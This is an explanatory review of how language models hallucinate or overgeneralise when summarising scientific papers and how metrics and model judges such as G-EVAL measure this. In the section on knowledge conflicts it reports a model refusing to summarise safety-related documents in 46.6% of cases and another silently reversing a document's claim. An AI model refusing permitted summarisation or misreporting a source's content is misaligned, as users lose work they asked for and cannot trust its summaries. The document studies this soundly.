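# Hallucination in AI summaries of scientific papers, and how model judges such as G-EVAL score it

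## Summaries of papers, unsupported claims and the measures used

Language models that summarise scientific papers sometimes write statements that the papers do not support. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations; a plainer name is unsupported claims. Finding them by hand requires a reader who knows the field and has time to go through the paper, so many research groups use a second language model as a judge. This model judge takes the paper and the summary as input and returns a score or a label. The best-known judging method is G-EVAL, which a Microsoft team published in 2023. Researchers test a judge by comparing its results with human ratings of the same summaries.

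In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes asking Anthropic's model Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper that he and Kirsten Jack had published in 2018. For the paper, they ran poetry workshops with a mental health group in Manchester and with asylum seekers and refugees in Bristol, then analysed the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. According to Claude's summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not cover memory, and does not contain the 27% figure. The summary also gave the wrong publication year, 2019.

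Illingworth caught this only because the paper was his. The summary read like an abstract, and a precise figure suggests that somebody has checked it. One anecdote is not enough to estimate an error rate. Illingworth also doesn't say whether he pasted in the text or only named the paper, and a model without the text has to write from memory. He adds that newer models have worked much better for him. The errors he sees now are mostly overclaims, in which the source is real but the summary goes further than the source does.

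### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness, which many papers call factual consistency, is the degree to which the source supports everything in a summary. A faithful summary can paraphrase the source or state something a reader could infer from it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) allow both in their definition in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Factuality, strictly, is truth about the world, but many papers use the word when they measure faithfulness. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024) try to clear up this confusion in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*.

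Whether a summary is supported by its source does not determine whether it is true. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. The article does not mention the year of the election, but one model's summary put it in 2016, which was correct and, by the definition above, unsupported. Qi and colleagues describe a news text that wrongly calls Taylor Swift's album *1989* "1988". A summary that repeats the error is faithful to the text but false, and silently correcting the title would make it true but unfaithful. A summary of a scientific paper can likewise report a mistaken result faithfully.

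Maynez and colleagues argued that a true addition should not count as an error if it makes the summary better. This view has some merit, because journalists often add background. By their strict count, 76.9% of the BBC's own one-sentence summaries contained something that the article did not support. But they also found that more than 90% of the material that models added was wrong, so accepting additions in 2020 would have let in far more false statements than true ones. Additions are a further problem in summaries of scientific papers, because readers take a summary as a report of what the paper found and will cite the paper for whatever the summary says. Even a true statement is therefore a defect if the paper does not support it. Truth is also harder to check than support. The raters who checked news summaries for truth could use Wikipedia or Google, whereas a new experimental result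 may have no second source.

In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024 and found that faithfulness to the input was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge. In 11 papers, the reviewers could not tell what the raters had checked the text against, and five papers did not define hallucination.

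Some unsupported claims contradict the source, like the year 2019 in the summary of Illingworth's paper, and others add to it, like the 27% gain in memory. The usual terms are "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but their meanings have changed. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document, whether or not the document contradicts the result, and an extrinsic one brings in material from elsewhere. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses "intrinsic" only for claims that the source contradicts and "extrinsic" only for additions that are also not factual. It classes acceptable additions, such as common knowledge, as "benign" hallucinations and disputed cases as "questionable" ones.

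A model's error rate and rank can both depend on which kinds of claims count as errors, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes. Bao and colleagues had experts label summaries by ten models, mostly summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth when only clearly unwanted claims counted, with such claims in 49% of its summaries. Counting benign and questionable claims as well raised the share to 84% and moved the model down to a tie for seventh.

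### Why shared words are a poor guide

Long before model judges, researchers scored summaries by counting words. The standard tool, *ROUGE* (2004), counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. It gives every word equal weight, even one that reverses the meaning. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, illustrate this with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation. Adding "not" leaves all seven original words in place, so the single-word version of ROUGE gives 0.93 out of 1. Similarly, if a twenty-word sentence says 72% instead of 27%, nineteen words still match. ROUGE also doesn't use the source text. In the London case, the BBC's reference summary contained "2016" too, so the unsupported word would have raised the score.

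ROUGE agrees weakly with human raters, as one would expect. On a scale where 1 means the same ordering of summaries and 0 means no relation, Maynez and colleagues found that ROUGE scores correlated with faithfulness at only 0.16 to 0.20. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, report 0.12 to 0.19 on a different set of news summaries. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) breaks the errors down by type and shows that ROUGE does detect some additions from outside the article, which tend to bring new words. ROUGE's correlation is negative for errors about who did what to whom, which can consist entirely of the source's own words.

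Researchers first tried specialised models as a replacement. Maynez and colleagues used a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness. Wang and colleagues generated questions from the summary, answered them once from the summary and once from the source, and compared the answers. On one set of news summaries, this method's scores had a linear correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, compared with 0.18 for the word-pair version of ROUGE, but on a set with freer wording the correlation was only 0.17. A general language model needs only a prompt and costs much less than human raters. Among the conference and journal papers on hallucination that Schmidtová and colleagues screened, one used model judges in 2023 and 40 did in 2024.

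### Comparing scores: rho, tau and ties

Evaluating a judge that scores summaries from 1 to 5 calls for a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how similarly two raters order the same items. Suppose a human rater and a judge each rank five summaries, and the judge swaps the best two but otherwise matches the human. Spearman's rho uses the difference in rank, *d*, for each summary. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of summaries. Two summaries are each one place off, so Σ*d*² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. Five summaries make ten pairs, and the human and the judge order nine of them the same way and one the opposite way, so tau is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Because the two measures give different values for the same judge, a rho from one study can't be compared directly with a tau from another.

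Neither rho nor tau measures agreement. If the judge scores every summary exactly one point higher than the human does, both equal 1 even though the judge and the human never give the same score. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, therefore treats correlations as signs of association, not of reliability in the strict sense. A judge with a constant offset can be used to rank summaries, but not to count how many fall below a given standard.

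Ties can make Kendall's tau misleading. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) use the example of six translations to which a human gives error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic scorer returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one pair out of 15 wrong. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the translations in all six pairs that the human had tied. Tau-b, the most common version of tau, is almost the same for both scorers, at 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose counting the share of pairs that a scorer gets right, including ties, which gives 0.93 and 0.60.

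Ties matter for model judges because these judges tend to give whole-number scores. Deutsch and colleagues examined a GPT-4-based scorer that tied between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. Ties can also inflate a scorer's results. When they rounded one metric's fine-grained scores into a few broad bins, its average tau-b rose sharply, partly because groups in which every item had the same score dropped out of the average. Liu and colleagues give a similar warning about G-EVAL's tau when the judge returns whole numbers.

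### Comparing labels: balanced accuracy, kappa, alpha and AC1

Other judges label each claim as supported or unsupported. Accuracy is a bad test for them because most claims in most summaries are supported. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a judge that labels them all as supported is 90% accurate, even though it misses every unsupported claim. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsupported claims that the judge catches (here 0%) and the share of supported claims that it passes (100%). This judge scores 50%, the same as the expected score from random guessing.

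Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using balanced accuracy to choose between judges. In their example from safety testing, 83 of 1,000 responses broke the rules. One judge caught 57% of these and had an accuracy of 90%; another caught 76% and had an accuracy of 85%. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, with 0.75 for the first and 0.81 for the second. Collot and colleagues call the second judge better, and for comparing error rates between models they are probably right. But it raises 64 more false alarms while catching 16 more violations, so someone who has to recheck every flag by hand might prefer the first.

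Balanced accuracy assumes that the human labels are correct. Raters often disagree, and researchers then use chance-corrected agreement, which removes the agreement that guessing would produce. For two raters, Cohen's kappa is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two raters each label 90 of 100 claims as supported, and they agree on 90 of the 100, *P*ₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would say "supported" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and "unsupported" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so *P*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

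Many statisticians regard this drop from 90% to 0.44 as a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* places the risk where one label covers more than 60% of cases, which would include nearly any set of claims from summaries. But the low figure also reflects real disagreement. In the example, both raters flag the same five claims, and each flags another five that the other accepts, so they agree on only a third of the 15 claims that either flagged. If the unsupported claims matter most, 0.44 describes the raters' agreement better than 90% does.

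Krippendorff's alpha addresses the same problem by measuring disagreement. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the 100 claims, *D*ₒ is 0.10 and *D*ₑ, from pairing the 200 pooled labels at random, is 0.181, so alpha is 0.45, slightly above kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it can handle any number of raters, missing data, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. With squared distances, for example, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Wang and colleagues obtained alphas of 0.51 and 0.34 from crowd workers who checked news summaries. Bao and colleagues, whose raters were mostly specialists in hallucination, got alphas as low as 0 before the raters discussed their differences. Afterwards, alpha reached 0.68 with two categories, unwanted claims and consistent or benign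 ones, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third. The uncertainty in such labels carries over to any judge's score measured against them.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two labels, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives this term as each label's share multiplied by the remainder, with the results added: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For the same 100 claims, AC1 is therefore (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or 0.88. As one label becomes dominant, kappa's chance term grows and AC1's shrinks, so the two measures differ most when unsupported claims are rare.

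Kappa and AC1 also differ on real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. The study applies the same set of verbal labels to both, calling the kappa "moderate" and the AC1 "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* rejects that practice because the labels are meant for kappa and the two values are not comparable. That seems right, since the same ratings can produce 0.44 on one measure and 0.88 on the other. *VeriFact* (2025), which tests a model that checks machine-written clinical text against patients' records, reports raw percentage agreement first, with AC1 beside it.

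## Why language models write claims the paper does not support

An unsupported claim can come from a model's training, from the way the model processes the paper, or from the writing of the summary. Researchers have measured some of these effects but have only plausible explanations for others. The examples below use this invented sentence from an abstract: "In 84 adults with mild asthma, twelve weeks of velorin cut night-time symptoms by 18% compared with placebo, but lung function did not improve."

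### Training on summaries that go beyond their sources

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training raises the probability it gives to each token that comes next in the training text. Before general chatbots, developers usually trained summarisers on documents paired with human-written reference summaries. As Maynez and colleagues point out, this training rewards a model for matching the reference summary whether or not the document supports it. If reference summaries of drug trials often name the manufacturer, the model learns to name one for velorin too, even if the abstract doesn't.

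The BBC summaries in their study had this defect. Each was the introductory sentence that a journalist had placed above the article. More than three quarters of these sentences contained information that was not in the article, as did 73% to 79% of the summaries by four systems trained on them. The similar figures suggest that the systems learned to add information from the references, although Maynez and colleagues did not train the same systems on cleaned references to check. Bad references can't explain all the errors, because only 7.4% of the journalists' sentences misused material from the article itself, compared with 17% to 20% of the systems' summaries.

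A more faithful system can score lower against the same references. *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes a method that steers a model away from unsupported words as it writes. The method lowered scores against the BBC references, which the paper attributes to unsupported content in those references. Current chatbots learn to summarise as one task among many, so a single flawed collection of news summaries matters less than it did in 2020.

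### Why training encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model would make errors even if every sentence in its training data were true. Their team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid statements as they occur in real text and half errors picked at random, and call its error rate *c*. Then the probability that the model generates an error is at least

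2*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The proof splits twice the classifier's error rate into the share of valid statements it rejects and the share of errors it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model generates errors at least a tenth of the time. Every rejected valid statement has a low probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements the same total share that they have in real text. The valid ones can contribute at most |*V*|/|*E*| to that total, so errors must make up the rest. The term *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated in this sense, and standard training on text keeps it small.

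The bound is highest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and other people's birthdays don't help a model tell which is right. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has never seen from the share it has seen exactly once, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

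This applies to a base model, which has learned only from raw text. Developers then train it further and could teach it to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores none, a model that is 30% sure scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and penalising errors accordingly. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so the same guess would score 0.3 − 0.7 × 9, or −6, on average. Their argument about incentives is convincing, but they do not report an experiment in which new scoring rules lowered a model's error rate.

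### What changes when the paper is in the prompt

The birthday argument is about recall, but a summariser doesn't need to recall that the velorin trial had 84 participants, because the number is in the prompt. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, fits summaries even less well. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version covers only text written without a prompt and defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the kind of documents used in training. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it correctly reported a finding that Wikipedia lacks.

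The 2025 version does include prompts and covers errors about text in the prompt, but these errors have a different cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. They attribute the error to a model that is poor at the task, not to missing knowledge. Misreading a paper is the same sort of error, and the theory allows for better models to make fewer of them.

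Models can still guess when asked for information missing from the text, such as the participants' mean age in the velorin abstract. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) put such questions to 35 open-weight models. A program generated the documents from a database, so Roig could score the answers without a model judge. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions, and other leading models to 5–7%. One large Qwen3 model was right on 89% of all questions but still made up answers to 23% of the unanswerable ones. Roig works for an AI company, Kamiwaza, and tested question answering, not summaries. The risk is probably lower in a free-form summary, which can leave out the mean age. Filling in a form with compulsory fields for age, country and sample size is closer to Roig's test.

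### When the paper contradicts what the model learned

Prior knowledge can also override a fact stated in the paper. A model that has learned from many other trials that asthma drugs improve lung function might write that velorin did too, even if the paper reports that it did not. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) explains that they usually study it by changing a name or fact in a document and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

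*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in summaries, using 940 pairs of short documents. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair used the same template, but one claim agreed with what models had learned and the other contradicted it. Twenty-two model versions from eight families summarised the documents, and a model judge decided whether each summary reported the claim as written. Summaries that did so but added a separate disclaimer still counted as faithful.

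Every model was less faithful to the contrary documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap grew from 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model to 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. The gap was close to zero on subjects where the models had no firm prior answer, including open scientific questions. Because only the claim differed within each pair, this is strong evidence that the difference came from what the models had learned, not from difficulty in reading.

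Some unfaithful responses, however, contained no unsupported claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related topics it refused to summarise in 46.6% of cases and reversed the document's claim without saying so in only 1.3%. A 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases on these topics, up from 6.2% before preference training, the stage that adjusts a model towards responses that raters prefer. Zahraei and colleagues suspect that this training penalises faithful summaries of objectionable claims. When they rebuilt a smaller model's training pairs to favour faithful summaries, its overall gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, so the explanation is at least partly right.

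The effect is probably much smaller for most scientific papers than the headline figures. The contrary documents made false or offensive claims, and the gap was widest for health misinformation and social bias. When 19 open-weight models answered a question about each document instead of summarising it, the gap averaged 30.6 points on such topics and 9.5 on ordinary facts and mathematics. Most papers report something on which a model has no firm prior answer. The risk is in papers that overturn an accepted result, such as failed replications or trials in which a popular treatment did not work.

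Telling a model to be faithful does not reliably help. When Zahraei and colleagues added such an instruction for 15 models, the median improvement was 8.8 points, but five models got worse. They traced part of the decline in one of the five, Gemma 3 12B, to the instruction's wording. It prohibited adding any opinion, which also ruled out the disclaimers that had let the model report a claim faithfully while disagreeing with it.

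### Long inputs and damaged tables

Models also use some parts of a long input more than others. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes the original "lost in the middle" experiment, in which models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the input. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) reports the same pattern in summaries. Every base model took too little evidence from the middle, whereas the reference summaries in all but one collection drew evenly on the whole text.

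The middle of a paper usually contains the methods and results. Suppose the velorin paper reports there that the drug helped only patients who also used a steroid inhaler. A summary that omits this is incomplete, and if it also recommends velorin for mild asthma in general, it makes a claim the paper does not support. The experiments measured only where the evidence came from, so it is an inference that omissions lead to unsupported claims.

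Long inputs can make a model less accurate even when it finds the right passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Results for larger models varied widely. When the padding was only blank space, GPT-4o lost one point on these problems and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points. Roig also found more invented answers with longer inputs. The lowest rate of invented answers for any model nearly tripled between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens the rate exceeded 10% for every model that could handle the length.

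Input length is a greater concern for a review of twenty papers than for a summary of one. A 6,000-word paper is about 8,000 tokens, at the usual estimate of 0.75 words per token. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B summarise Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and used GPT-4 to judge how faithful the summaries were. Faithfulness was 83.3% for the shortest texts and 86.8% for the longest, with no clear trend in between.

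Some errors arise before the model receives the text. Many tools extract plain text from a PDF, which typically records each character's position on the page but not which row or column a number belongs to. A table can come out as a string of numbers without their headings. If the velorin row reads "42 18 31", and 31 is the percentage of patients with headaches, a model may report that symptoms fell by 31%. An exponent can turn into an ordinary digit, so that 10⁻³ becomes "10-3", and extraction may keep only the caption of a figure. These examples are based on how the format works, not on measurements of how often such errors affect summaries.

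### Compression, fusion and sampling

A summary has to be shorter than its source, and qualifiers are easy to cut. "Velorin cuts asthma symptoms by 18%" takes almost all its words from the abstract, but it omits that the asthma was mild, the symptoms occurred at night and the trial lasted twelve weeks. Another cause is fusion, which joins findings that the paper reports separately. If 30 of the participants went on taking velorin for a year without serious side effects, a model might write that "velorin was safe and effective for a year in 84 adults". Each part of that sentence comes from the paper, but the combined claim is unsupported because only 30 of the 84 adults took velorin for a year.

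*FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences copied less and condensed more of the source. This is an association in older models and may not be causal, since passages that are hard to summarise may also need more rewriting. It is consistent with the observation that summarisers which only copy sentences are largely faithful.

Errors also become more common towards the end of long summaries. Yang and colleagues divided summaries into atomic claims, each carrying a single piece of information, and used a classifier to score how well the source supported each one. In long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the last fifth scored 3.3 to 11.8 points below the average of the rest. The decline also appeared in summaries of papers from arXiv and PubMed. In 45-sentence summaries of PubMed papers, the score fell below 0.5 out of 1 near the end. The decline was smaller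 in summaries of 100 to 200 words, and Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline.

Yang and colleagues suggest that as a model writes, it relies more on its own earlier sentences and less on the source. Llama's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it uses each earlier token, shifted in this way, but Mistral's did not, and the Llama result is only a correlation. Part of the decline may also come from the measurement. The classifier compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so it can give a low score to a correct claim that combines two pieces. If later sentences combine more pieces, their scores will be too low. Whatever the cause, summarising the source in sections and merging the results reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.0.

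Finally, the software chooses each token from the model's probabilities, usually with some randomness. Suppose that after "cut night-time symptoms by" the model gives "18" a probability of 0.97 and one wrong number 0.03. If a summary contains 20 such numbers and the software samples each according to its probability, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, which reduces the chance to about 2%. At 0, it always takes the most probable token. This removes random errors, but if a damaged table has made the wrong number the most probable one, the error appears every time.

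Low temperature has not reliably prevented unsupported claims. Roig found that a temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in about 60% of cases, yet most models invented fewer answers at higher settings. For six models Roig compared in detail, changing the temperature moved accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points, while the best and worst of all the models were 72 points apart. The choice of model therefore matters far more, but temperature, like instructions to be accurate, can also affect how broadly a summary states its conclusions.

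### A pilot study of prompts for scientific summaries

Users can't retrain a model, but they can change the prompt or have the model revise its draft in response to a critique. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tested seven prompts on the abstracts of eight papers about yeast. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no example summaries. Six open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters summarised every abstract with every prompt, producing 336 summaries.

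The baseline prompt was the word "Summarise" followed by the abstract. One alternative asked for a concise abstract, and another also specified five headings, from background to conclusion. The other four prompts used the baseline wording but repeated one or two sentences from the abstract at the end. These were either key sentences, which software selected for their closeness to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion", or sentences chosen at random from the rest. Jaaouine and King measured how similar each summary was to the abstract, using three versions of ROUGE and three measures meant to capture similarity in meaning.

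| Prompt | Mean similarity to the abstract |
|---|---|
| Concise abstract | 0.505 |
| Baseline | 0.545 |
| Concise abstract with five headings | 0.576 |
| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Repeating either key or random sentences significantly increased the ROUGE scores. Asking for a concise abstract significantly lowered the three meaning-based scores, and adding the headings did not significantly change them. Jaaouine and King conclude that prompts could affect hallucinations in scientific summaries.

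Similarity to the abstract is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model can raise it by copying. A summary that reproduced the whole abstract would get a perfect ROUGE score and be useless. ROUGE can also score a false summary higher than a true one, because reversing a sentence's meaning barely changes its score. The velorin sentence scores 0.94 on the single-word version of ROUGE when only its ending is changed, to "and lung function did improve". An accurate rewording, "Patients with mild asthma who took velorin had fewer nocturnal symptoms than controls but no better lung function", scores 0.38.

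The results suggest that the models were copying from the abstracts. Repeating random sentences in the prompt made the summaries more similar to the key sentences than repeating the key sentences did (0.502 against 0.411 when the prompt repeated two sentences). The random sentences excluded the key ones, so the models had apparently reproduced more of the abstract in general. This may well reduce invented material, since copied sentences are usually faithful, but the scores don't measure this. Jaaouine and King list the lack of human validation and the small number of abstracts among their limitations. Finding out whether any of the prompts reduced hallucinations would require checking the claims in the 336 summaries against the abstracts.

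## Conclusions broader than the study

A summary that drops qualifiers such as "mild" or "twelve weeks" can state a broader conclusion than the paper does without inventing anything. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for such overgeneralisations.

### Three shifts in wording

One way a summary can broaden a study's conclusion is by turning a result about particular people into a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". For example, the generic "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" doesn't specify whether the drugs help some patients, most or all. In one trial, patients who took aspirin after a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis had more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than patients who took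 enoxaparin. In its summary, Llama 3.3 wrote that enoxaparin "is more effective than aspirin" after these operations, and left out the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period.

Summaries can also shift from past to present tense. An abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change makes a finding about the people in the trial read like a general fact about coffee.

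The third shift turns a description into a recommendation. One abstract said that its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators". According to Claude 2's summary, communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs". Some of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples are less clear. One abstract said that its results supported the use of the Mediterranean diet in patients who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach", which is only slightly stronger than what the abstract already recommended.

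### How the study counted them

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, though the six newest models, tested in March 2025, received only the medical ones. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also wrote 600 summaries of 100 full-length clinical articles.

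Of the three main prompts, the simple one asked for a summary of the main findings, and the systematic one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. The accuracy prompt, quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns*, told the model to "stay faithful to the source material" and not to introduce inaccuracies.

Two coders marked each original and each summary as "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one generic, present-tense claim or recommendation, and otherwise as "restricted". A third researcher independently coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Agreement was probably this high because the criteria are largely grammatical, and a coder can see that a verb is in the present tense without deciding how much the change of tense matters.

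### Results

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 others already contained a generalised conclusion, so the models could broaden few of the non-medical conclusions. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the medical abstracts had 30 more generalised conclusions than the abstracts themselves, while its summaries of the others had only three more. The best-known figures therefore describe medical research, where authors and journals word conclusions carefully.

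On the medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. These percentages subtract the abstracts a model narrowed from those it broadened. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed three, which gives 45%. Llama 3.3 reached 69%, ChatGPT-4.5 21%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11%. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. That is true of ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but with the same prompt and abstracts, DeepSeek (26%) did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo (30%) and Llama 2 (31%).

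The study compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists summarise research for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the specialists. Odds are the share of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the share without one. If 30% of the specialists' summaries had one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 68%, a little over twice as many. The result therefore does not mean that the models' summaries were "nearly five times as likely" to contain one, the wording used in both the paper and Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*.

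The pooled ratio also combines models that differ widely. The paper's regression coefficients imply an odds ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, accessed through its API, and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison included no Claude models. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, but they are a strict standard. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a university press office might exaggerate more.

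### Whether a change of tense is only style

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that readers expect many of these shifts in a summary, which has to make findings understandable without repeating every condition. The study's breakdown partly supports this objection. For the four older models, the number of summaries counted as overgeneralised equals the number that moved from past to present tense, with every prompt. With the simple prompt, for example, GPT-4 Turbo had 41 of each among 200 summaries. This follows from the definitions, since a generic is always in the present tense. The headline figure is therefore in effect a count of tense changes. The changes went beyond tense, however, since 51 summaries in the same set introduced a generic and five introduced a recommendation.

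*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tense or hedging of a conclusion affects how readers interpret it. The participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They read 18 one-sentence conclusions, each written as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). They rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it or read more. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

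Across all groups, readers rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generic ones on how broadly they applied, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points lower. Tense therefore has a small effect on what readers take from a conclusion, but the effect was smallest for laypeople, who most need the cue. Psychologists lowered their ratings for the past tense by about half a point more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by about a quarter of a point more. Laypeople still thought that past-tense findings applied broadly. Peters and colleagues conclude that writing in the past tense may not stop lay readers from overgeneralising, which weakens the 2025 paper's advice to make models use it.

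ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek both rated generics as applying more widely than any group of people did. Compared with laypeople's ratings, psychologists' were 0.32 points lower and biomedical researchers' 0.48 lower, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 higher and DeepSeek's 0.53 higher. The final question was which wording best describes a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "the study suggests" and 6% the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often because it was clearer for non-experts, but DeepSeek did so in only 4%. This may help explain why some models write so many generics, but the study did not compare these answers with the same models' summaries.

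### Whether the broader claim was justified

Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. A large trial with a representative sample may well justify saying that a drug works, and they acknowledge that science depends on such generalisations. But they argue that when someone asks only for a summary, it should keep the original text's scope. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters adds that a generalisation can seem harmless or helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

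The reply holds for faithfulness. But that means the 73% for Llama 3.3 is the rate at which its summaries departed from the authors' wording, and the share that would mislead a doctor is unknown. Its summary of a trial in young people with type 2 diabetes probably would. The paper reported that weekly dulaglutide at two specified doses improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks compared with placebo. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, without giving a dose or period.

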